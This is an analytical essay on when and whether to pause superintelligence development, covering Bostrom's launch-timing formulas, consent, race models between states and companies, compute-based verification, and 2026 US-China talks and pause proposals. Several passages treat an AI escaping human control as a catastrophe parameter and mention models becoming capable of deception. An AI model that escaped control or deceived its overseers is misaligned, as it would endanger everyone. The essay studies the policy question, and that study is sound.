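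Besides the omission of future people, Haggstrom points out that existing people care about more than their own years of well-being. Many want their descendants to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom does consider concern for others, but only for others now alive, and finds that the effects roughly cancel because the young care about the old and the old about the young. Nothing similarly offsets a wish for humanity to outlast everyone now living. Haggstrom expects that an average person would not accept a 95, 20 or even 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

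The expected-years calculation also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote, where he allows the risk to stand for the expected fraction of the population killed. One reader thought that this undermined much of Bostrom's argument. If 3 percent of people survived, they could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about what comes afterward should think the 97 percent chance of extinction is worse.

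The best time to launch also differs among people alive now. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that a person with 10 years left to live should favor launching once the risk is below 48 percent, while a person with 60 years left should wait until it is 13 percent. If the initial risk were 50 percent, the first would wait about four months and the second almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that the sick, the old and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should prefer an earlier launch. People who call for a long pause seldom answer this serious argument.

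Yet the early launch would impose the risk on the young without asking them. Haggstrom insists on informed consent. He concedes that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In reply to another critic, he said that the patient in his surgery example would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis can inform a choice whoever makes it. But a patient who consents to surgery risks only her own life, while voters who accepted the risk from superintelligence would accept it for everyone else too.

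### When future generations count

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he considered all the people who might ever live. He argued that even very long delays in technological development can be justified if they lower existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years by surviving, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would add 10 million expected years of flourishing, far more than a 10,000-year delay would take away. In a later paper, which Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

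The conclusion holds only if humanity survives the delay. A minimal model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom summarizes, includes the risk that it won't. Other threats might end civilization in any year before the launch, and the launch carries its own one-time risk. Waiting is better as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than other threats lower humanity's chance of surviving until then. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year and other threats have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilization each year, the launch should wait until its risk is just under 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years. If other threats had a 1 percent chance of ending civilization each year, the wait would be about eight years and the risk at launch about 8.7 percent.

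Other existential dangers are a good reason to end a pause eventually, but they would have to be very large to rule out a pause of several years. At an initial AI risk of 20 percent, they would justify an immediate launch only if they had about a 2.6 percent chance of destroying civilization every year, which would leave humanity roughly a 7 percent chance of surviving the century.

A person doesn't have to give distant generations full weight to want a longer delay than the person-affecting model recommends. In Bostrom's model, if the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching after ten years instead of eight months would lower the life expectancy of existing people by about 9 percent and cut the chance of extinction from 18.6 to 7 percent. Anyone willing to give up a tenth of their own expected years for humanity's future would accept the longer delay.

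### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

Much of the benefit expected from AI is higher income, and an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) studies how long a planner who maximizes total welfare should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

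A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. The planner can stop at any time and permanently keep the higher consumption. Continuing is worthwhile as long as a 10 percent rise in consumption is worth more than 1 percent of the value of being alive. That is true when a year of life is worth less than ten times that year's consumption. Suppose that at the start it is worth five times that year's consumption.

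| Value of each doubling of consumption, compared with the previous doubling | Years until the planner should stop | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50 | 39% |
| Half | 6 | 6% |
| A quarter | 3 | 3% |

As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to the things they can buy, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything becomes harder to justify. If extra consumption loses value quickly, this happens after only a few years. The three planners accept very different risks even though they agree about the danger and the growth rate. Similarly, in the running table, someone who thinks that the gains from AI are mostly wealth, and that further wealth matters little, might lower Proceed's value in Safe from 100 to 50. Expected value would then favor Pause over Proceed when the chance of danger exceeds 20 percent, instead of 60 percent.

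Jones also found that the tolerable risk is much higher if AI lowers mortality, because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. Extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption, if they lose value at all. Someone who counted only years of life would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 50 percent to double her life expectancy, even if AI made her no richer. The case for accepting large risks therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

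Economic growth may itself affect safety, because richer societies spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued from this in 2020 that the world may be in a "time of perils", when it can build weapons that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period and improve long-run survival, even if it raises the danger for a while. This argument is harder to apply to AI, because the technology that would speed up growth is also the suspected source of the danger.

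Bostrom accepts that anti-aging treatments developed without superintelligence, for example with specialized AI, could considerably lengthen the best delay before launching it. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a launch in 50 years might make sense, since most people now alive would live to see it. Miotti's proposed ban, which covers only superintelligence, would forgo much less if those treatments arrived while it lasted. But Bostrom thinks substantial effects on death rates would take time, because treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

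### Miracles

Sunstein warned that new technologies may bring "miracles" that mirror their worst cases. An argument from miracles uses this symmetry against precaution. If we can't rule out that AI will end humanity, the argument goes, we also can't rule out that it will end disease and poverty. Anyone who lets an uncertain catastrophe decide the matter should therefore explain why an uncertain miracle can't decide it the other way. This is hardest for someone who values extinction at minus infinity, because an opponent can value the miracle at plus infinity, which leaves the expected value undefined.

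One reply is that extinction would permanently destroy the benefits of advanced AI along with everything people already have, while a pause would only postpone those benefits, provided that development can restart. People would still lose welfare and lives in the meantime. But under Bostrom's own formulas, even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, a person who discounts the future at 3 percent should wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent and safety work is cutting it by 10 percent a year. If safety work halves the risk every year, she should wait whenever it is above about 7 percent. Larger benefits increase both what she loses by waiting and what she loses if the launch fails.

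This reply fails against a permanent ban, which gives up the miracle forever. A defender of such a ban must argue that losing everything differs in kind from forgoing a gain, however great. Most people draw this distinction in ordinary life. They would refuse to stake their home on good odds of winning a mansion, and they would not see missing out on the mansion as losing something they owned.

The distinction between forgoing a benefit and losing what we already have is much less convincing to someone who is dying. For her, forgoing a cure means losing everything, and she will see little difference between an AI that kills her and a policy that lets her disease do so. Bostrom extends her position to all of us when he remarks that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence. That is true of each person now alive, but humanity has always outlived its members. Whether the two kinds of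 loss differ therefore depends on whether humanity's survival has value beyond the lives of the people now alive.

A defender of the ban could say instead that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. On this view, it is worse for a government to share responsibility for killing everyone by permitting a launch than to forbid the launch and leave people to die of diseases it did not cause. Many people accept some difference of this kind, and drug regulators seem to rely on it when they withhold an untested medicine from patients who might have benefited. An unlimited difference is harder to defend, because it gives no weight to the deaths a government fails to prevent. If a year's delay led to tens of millions of deaths that a safe system would have prevented, a regulator who ignored them would hardly be acting cautiously for the people she serves.

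### Which judgments decide the length of a pause

The rows of the table below differ only in what people value and how dangerous the rest of the world is. In every row the initial risk is 20 percent, safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, and the decision maker maximizes expected value. The first three rows use Bostrom's constant death rate, and the last two use Binder's rule.

| What the decision maker counts | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
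|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people now alive | 18.6% | 8 months |
| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 15.1% | 2.6 years |
| The same, discounted, with life twice as good after launch | 24.7% | none |
| Humanity's survival, with other dangers at 1% a year | 8.7% | 8 years |
| Humanity's survival, with other dangers at 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 29 years |

The most important judgment is whether to count people who do not yet exist. Among those who count only existing people, the answer depends on how much they care about years far in the future, how much better they expect life to become, and whether the interests of the old and sick should outweigh those of the young. For those who also count future generations, the remaining question, how dangerous the world is without advanced AI, is mostly factual. Better forecasts of AI catastrophe would change every row of the table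 but would not settle any of these value judgments.

None of the five decision makers would pause forever. With Bostrom's numbers, 3 percent discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, a permanent ban beats an immediate launch only if the risk is above 44 percent, and it beats every later launch only if safety research makes no progress. Someone who wants a permanent ban must therefore believe these conditions roughly hold, reject expected value, or think that no future benefit could justify the risk.

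## Rival countries and companies

Bostrom's formulas give the best date for one decision maker to launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf, but no government or company has that power. If one of them waits, another may launch first, and waiting then makes no one safer. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

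The main practical objection to a pause is that rival countries and companies would keep building. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes a warning from the think tank AEI that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, sums up the argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". If that prediction is right, a country that pauses gives up the benefits of AI, still faces the danger from its rival's systems, and may end up living on the rival's terms.

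### When the rival is also choosing

The table used so far had one decision-maker, and its columns were facts about AI that no policy could change. Suppose a rival country of equal strength also decides whether to proceed. If both proceed in Safe, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 100, and a 50% chance of living under the winner, worth 10, for an average of 55. If only the rival proceeds, the country that paused gets 10 in Safe. It gets 0 in Dangerous because a catastrophe abroad would kill its people too.

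| | Rival pauses, Safe | Rival pauses, Dangerous | Rival proceeds, Safe | Rival proceeds, Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Pause | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

With a rival, Pause's worst case falls from 40 to 0, the same as Proceed's, so the two options tie under maximin. Someone who would rather die than live under the rival might score subordination at −10, but the options would still tie, because a country can be subordinated by losing a race as well as by forfeiting it. Pausing alone can't rule out the rival's victory or the shared catastrophe, whereas an agreement that both sides keep rules out both. Minimax regret favors Proceed, as it did without a rival, because Proceed's largest regret is 40 and Pause's is 60.

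Expected value depends on how the rival behaves:

- If the rival pauses whatever happens, Pause beats Proceed once the probability p of Dangerous exceeds 60 percent, as before.
- If the rival proceeds whatever happens, Pause never beats Proceed.
- If the rival copies this country, the choice is between 40 and 55(1 − p), and Pause wins once p exceeds about 27 percent.

A government's announcement doesn't make an unsafe design safe, but it may affect what a rival does. The rival may stop because its competitor stopped, or speed up because it expects a race. A table that treats the rival's choice as fixed leaves out the case in which the rival stops in response. In that case, a pause is worthwhile at less than half the probability it would otherwise need.

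### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Critics of a moratorium usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. The LessWrong argument that minimax regret favors cheating on a pause reaches much the same conclusion by different reasoning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model of two states to dispute the prisoner's dilemma description in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

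Each state in the model either races toward superintelligence or pauses. Pausing means developing with every precaution, so one state still wins eventually, and safely. Racing makes a state faster but gives its system a 15 percent chance of escaping control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states get −C, where C is how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is, and can exceed 1.

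Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s the safety of racing (0.85), and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A racing state gains a speed advantage B = (1 − s)/σ over a pausing one. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If the rival races, a state does better to pause anyway when:

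C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

In one of the paper's cases, the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, so B is 1.5. For equal rivals P is 0.5, and a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The first threshold is then 1.59 and the second 8.86. The expected payoffs on either side of these thresholds are:

| Cost of losing control (C) | This state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
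|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 2 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| 2 | Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 10 | Pause | 0.50 | −1.04 |
| 10 | Race | −0.53 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the critics are right. Each state does better by racing whatever the rival does, so both race and get 0.28 each when they could have had 0.50. When C is 2, each state does best by matching the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one results depends on whether the states trust each other. When C is 10, each state should pause even if the other races. So someone who thinks losing control would be at least twice as bad as winning would be good, both measured from a safe defeat, should want to join a pause if she expects the rival to keep it. To justify pausing alone, she would have to think losing control nearly nine times as bad as winning would be good.

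*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) makes the same point with probabilities of extinction. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself. Suppose the risk is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have reason to get there first. If it isn't, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, which a better place in the world order may not justify. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice only if the others cooperate too. Carlsmith warns that expecting the other side to defect can cause it to do so. He also points out that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless, so the dispute over the odds still matters.

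The thresholds fall if winning matters less. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 in the paper's formulas reduces them from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and argues that racing serves nobody's self-interest. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also lowers the thresholds, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint will win. With W at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16.

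A lead makes it easier for the leader to pause alone but harder to get an agreement. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it would pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds 1.35. The state behind would keep racing against a paused leader until C exceeds 3.56, because the leader's pause gives it the best chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful. They cite open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In its plain-language account, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven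 concedes that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the gains from racing outweigh the harms.

### Racing into a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, even though this model too has both states suffering if either loses control. Two states can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan takes to mean AI that can do all human cognitive work at superhuman speed. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and brings that state a value V. Otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

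- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first beats coming second whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a state whose V falls there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

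For example, let π be 0.8, I be 10 and D be 1,000. A state will deploy to preempt its rival once V passes 12.5, although deployment is worth its risk only when V is above 262.5. If D is ten times as large, the threshold for deployment to be worth its risk rises to 2,512.5, but the state will still deploy once V passes 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V in which states deploy even though the risk isn't worth taking, and it doesn't deter any of them. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a side that holds back survives, so the destruction it would suffer if it struck first counts against striking.

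A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, coming second lowers its expected payoff by another 100. It would then deploy a worthless AGI just to keep the rival from going first. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

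The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy a system at least as dangerous. The model therefore has no outcome in which both refrain. Suppose V is 100 and we add that outcome, worth 0 to each state. Deploying first yields −130 and coming second yields −200, so a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait as well, as in Roussel and colleagues' game when C is 2. Tan explains that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. It describes well what happens once states no longer trust each other, but it doesn't show that they could never establish trust.

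Still, trust would be fragile if both states expected AGI to become worth deploying one day. Each would keep trying to deploy just before the other until they were back to deploying at V = 12.5. Tan therefore doubts that voluntary pauses would work and looks for ways to change the payoffs. A treaty could guarantee the loser a share of the prize. With the numbers above, a share of about 49 percent would delay deployment until V reached 512.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two states taken together. A regulator could instead require whoever deploys first to post collateral, which they would forfeit if independent assessors had not certified the system. The ideal sum is twice D, which Tan concedes nobody could post against global ruin, but a smaller sum would still help.

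The two models also differ on the effect of incidents. Roussel and colleagues expect unpredictable behavior by AI systems to raise the perceived cost of losing control and make a pause more attractive. Tan expects limited disasters to change nothing as long as the winner still takes everything.

### Companies in the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies join, each shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a critical number of companies, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative, yet they keep racing. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a company that leaves the race would still suffer any catastrophe the others cause,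 so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

In this model, if one company credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all may end up better off. This gives some support to Irving's plan for a company to stop first and invite others to follow, provided the others can see that it has stopped. Extra resources per company always bring AGI sooner in the model, but they can also make it safer when there are few companies. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few companies.

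In all three models the catastrophe also harms players who abstain, but the models differ on whether abstaining can prevent it. Roussel and colleagues' two states can prevent it by abstaining together, but neither can alone. Tan's state can't, because its rival will deploy anyway. A company in the economists' model can lower the risk by getting others to slow down, but can't remove it by leaving. Both models with states leave out the rest of the world; Tan's social cost, for example, includes only the two players' losses.

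Companies have another reason to underweight the danger. A company's owners can lose no more than their own lives and wealth, while a government answers for all its citizens. C should therefore be higher for a government than for a company it regulates, so the government could rationally impose a pause that none of its companies would choose.

### How much time a lead buys

Estimates of the American lead over China use different measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the US advantage in computing power at ten to one, while the AI Futures Project's example gives a catch-up time of about a year.

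Carlsmith gives a way to convert a lead in computing power into a lead in time. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every 8 months (plausible range 5 to 14). If the leader stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would draw level after a little over three halvings. The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases.

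| Rival's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| A tenth | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| A hundredth | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

These times apply only if the rival starts with the same algorithms and builds no new data centers. If it also doubled its own computing power every year, the middle estimate of 27 months would shrink to 16, not far from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year. AI that speeds up its own development would shorten all of these times, while a worldwide pause would lengthen them because researchers need computing power for experiments. The US restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but has licensed some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military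 SI*. Each sale makes it a little easier for Chinese developers to gain ground during an American pause.

On these figures, and if the ten-to-one ratio is right, the US could pause for one to two years before China caught up. That is long enough for the year of concentrated safety research in Gan's model, but much shorter than the waits of eight years or more that come out best in some of Bostrom's and Binder's calculations.

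### Pausing without an agreement

A company or country could pause alone immediately, because it doesn't need to verify anything about its rivals. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of doing this. An actor can "burn a lead", slowing down only while it remains ahead, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Burning a lead gives the actor only as much time as the lead lasts, perhaps 5 to 14 months for a company whose closest competitor has half its computing power and similar algorithms. Dropping out can last as long as the actor likes, but others continue to create the risk, so it helps mainly through the safety research the actor shares or the example it sets. For the example to work, rivals must be able to confirm that the actor has stopped.

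A domestic pause binds every company in one country and removes the race among them. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such a pause. A regulator can demand a detailed safety case before each new step, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any, and can keep companies' secrets from one another. A government can also inspect data centers on its territory and prosecute people who work in secret. Some secret work would continue, but he expects a serious ban to deter most of it, as bans on chemical weapons research do.

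A domestic pause requires a national lead. Ordinary safety rules use up very little of it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they take 1 to 2 percent of American computing power. If algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given result every 8 months, it makes up for a 2 percent loss in about a week. A complete halt, however, uses up the lead at full speed. *America First* suggests that the loss might be smaller than people fear, because if foreign laboratories build on the public releases of American ones, slowing those releases would slow them too. It acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models. If the dependence is large, a slower schedule of public releases might preserve the lead while American companies develop their models more carefully.

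### What an agreed pause needs

If both sides stop together, neither needs a lead, but each must be able to verify that the other has stopped. Computing power is relatively easy to check because advanced chips depend on a few firms, such as ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Frontier training also needs large, power-hungry data centers. Many proposed agreements therefore focus on chips and data centers.

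Research on algorithms leaves much less for an inspector to see. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years while party to a treaty without effective verification. In the table, a hidden project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power reaches the frozen frontier in about four and a half years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build a world-ending system for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, especially if it tightened its limits on computing power as algorithms improved. A pause of decades would require frighteningly close surveillance of researchers.

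The pause would also be hard to end, because assessors would have to examine a developer's most sensitive methods before approving a more powerful system. A national regulator can keep those methods from competitors, but an international body with Chinese and American staff probably couldn't. The leader would therefore have to accept losing much of its algorithmic advantage, and any leaked method would also help secret projects. An agreement that only stops development avoids this problem but has no way to approve a system that researchers have made safe.

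Monitoring can also destabilize a race near its end. Tan argues that reliable monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to AGI, because each can see that it has time. But once monitoring shows that one side is nearly ready, the other may deploy an unsafe system as a last attempt to avoid losing. Tan therefore proposes pairing monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, sharing the prize lowers W, which also makes the weaker state more willing to pause.

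An agreement would have to be backed partly by force. Carlsmith mentions sanctions, cyberattacks on forbidden projects, and building approved data centers where the other side could destroy them if cooperation broke down. He worries more that an international authority strong enough to stop every laboratory might concentrate power dangerously, and that a badly designed pause might shift the lead from democracies to authoritarian governments. He still thinks serious efforts toward restraint are worthwhile, but he wants advocates of restraint to admit these risks and accept that they could sometimes outweigh the benefits.

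### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Neither government had agreed to pause by December 2026. Trump said in September that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November, VOA reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, the word he now uses for AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it".

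His government has nevertheless opened talks. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). They are also setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

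Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

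These steps don't limit development or let either side check what the other is building. They could still help in a stag hunt, where each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Officials who exchange testing methods learn how seriously their counterparts take the danger, and a warning channel makes it less likely that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. But Trump's public refusal to slow down works against this, because it gives Beijing reason to expect a race.

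Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* places Washington and Beijing in Tan's suicide region, where each knows that the technology is unsafe but fears the other's victory more. Trump's remarks don't fit that description. If he thinks superintelligence is almost completely good, he expects to gain by deploying it, so for him C is low and racing is the best choice whatever China does. Xi's statements about human control are more cautious, but they don't show that China would stop. AEI's critic of a moratorium pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A reader commenting on *The Selfish Moratorium* says that Chinese policy documents are mostly about spreading cheap models through industry. If the reader is right, China may be less set on racing than Washington assumes, and an American offer of a mutual pause would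 have a better chance than its critics expect.

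## The rules behind pause proposals, laws and company thresholds

People who write petitions, company policies and laws on frontier AI rarely name the decision rule they are using, so readers usually have to infer it. The best clue is whether development would stop or continue if the evidence never improved. If it would stop, the drafters have put the burden of proof on developers, as maximin or catastrophe-triggered precaution would, and otherwise they have put it on whoever wants a restriction. It also helps to ask whether larger benefits from AI could change the drafters' answer, since under maximin they can't.

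### Calls to halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, with independent oversight, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard of proof, which Kaivanto places above 99 percent. They also wrote that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once people are confident that the risks will be manageable, which is close to stating catastrophe-triggered precaution as a rule.

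The letter's six-month pause doesn't fit its standard of safety beyond reasonable doubt. No laboratory has since shown that a frontier model meets that standard, so a laboratory that followed the letter literally would still be paused.

Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, but The Indian Express notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI did not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from them about systems that are. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. A halt has option value only if people learn something while it lasts. Amodei's objection is weaker against the letter's other purpose, because officials could have written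 protocols and set up oversight in 2023 without better models to study.

In October 2025 the institute published the much shorter Statement on Superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Lord Hunt repeated both conditions in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, when he urged the British government to lead the way to a treaty.

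Requiring consensus comes close to giving the most worried experts a veto. An official who picks the option with the best worst-case expected value over a range of probabilities also gives them one, because the highest probability of catastrophe decides the choice. If catastrophe scores −1,000 on the running table, Proceed beats Pause only when that probability is below about 5.5 percent. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put it at 20 percent and would have to lower its estimate below that threshold before the ban ended. The skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent would not affect the decision. The main question is then how many dissenters it takes to block a "broad" consensus.

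The condition of public support concerns consent rather than evidence. If every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still refused it, the ban would stay. Haggstrom's demand for the consent of a solid majority would produce the same result, but none of the decision rules discussed so far would.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares heads, has proposed a more elaborate international agreement. A coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of training runs, track AI chips to verify compliance, and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using current, safe applications, and the halt would end when development could proceed safely. Because people would keep existing AI, the proposal comes closer to meeting Rawls's condition that the chooser gives up little,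 so its drafters need not follow maximin strictly. They may not need a special decision rule at all, since someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not, as Soares does, can justify a halt by expected value.

Soares also argues from expert disagreement. In comments included in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2 to 20 percent, while others put it above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, it would be closed immediately.

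The bridge analogy gives good support for restricting AI but weaker support for halting it. Expected value explains why the bridge should be closed: a detour is a minor inconvenience, engineers can inspect the bridge and reopen it, and even the most optimistic engineer in the example gives a 2 percent chance of collapse. For AI, the result depends on the alternatives. With catastrophe valued at −1,000, License overtakes Proceed at a probability of 1.9 percent, so everyone in Soares's range should want some restriction. If License's checks always work, it then stays ahead of Pause up to 80 percent. If they miss a quarter of the dangers, and each miss is valued at −1,000, Pause overtakes License at about 13 percent, and someone at 20 percent would agree with Soares. But someone at 2 percent would rather proceed than rely on such checks.

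Andrea Miotti's proposal leaves the least room for later evidence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an essay in TIME, Miotti (2026) responds to the evidence dilemma by urging governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. His earlier essay called for a ban but gave no date or condition for lifting it. Together, the two essays suggest maximin applied to a single technology, though he doesn't name the rule and a very high estimate of the danger would lead to the same policy.

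### Calls to slow

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, would delay superintelligence without stopping AI development. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look*, companies in several countries would scale up slowly under a "verified slowdown" and publish everything except the trained models, so that outsiders could check their work.

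Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, put rough probabilities on several possible futures while the group was comparing plans, and he revised them when AI employees published their letter on pacing in July. He calls the numbers guesses but thinks having them is useful, so his rule is closest to expected value with uncertain odds. Bostrom's formula also gives a delay of about ten years for someone who starts from a 50 percent risk and expects safety work to cut it by a tenth each year. The scenario gives up much less than a halt would, because it still includes enormous economic growth and leaves only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

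The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signatories when it appeared. By a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, they included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. They asked for tools to pace development, not for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

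The signatories' stated reason is that society "may need the option to buy time". This is an option-value argument for having the power to slow down. People who disagree about the odds can all sign, as long as they think the tools for a slowdown might one day be useful. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. But the letter doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown, so even if the tools existed tomorrow, its signatories could still disagree about whether to use them. Fortune (2026) described the letter's language as careful and slightly vague.

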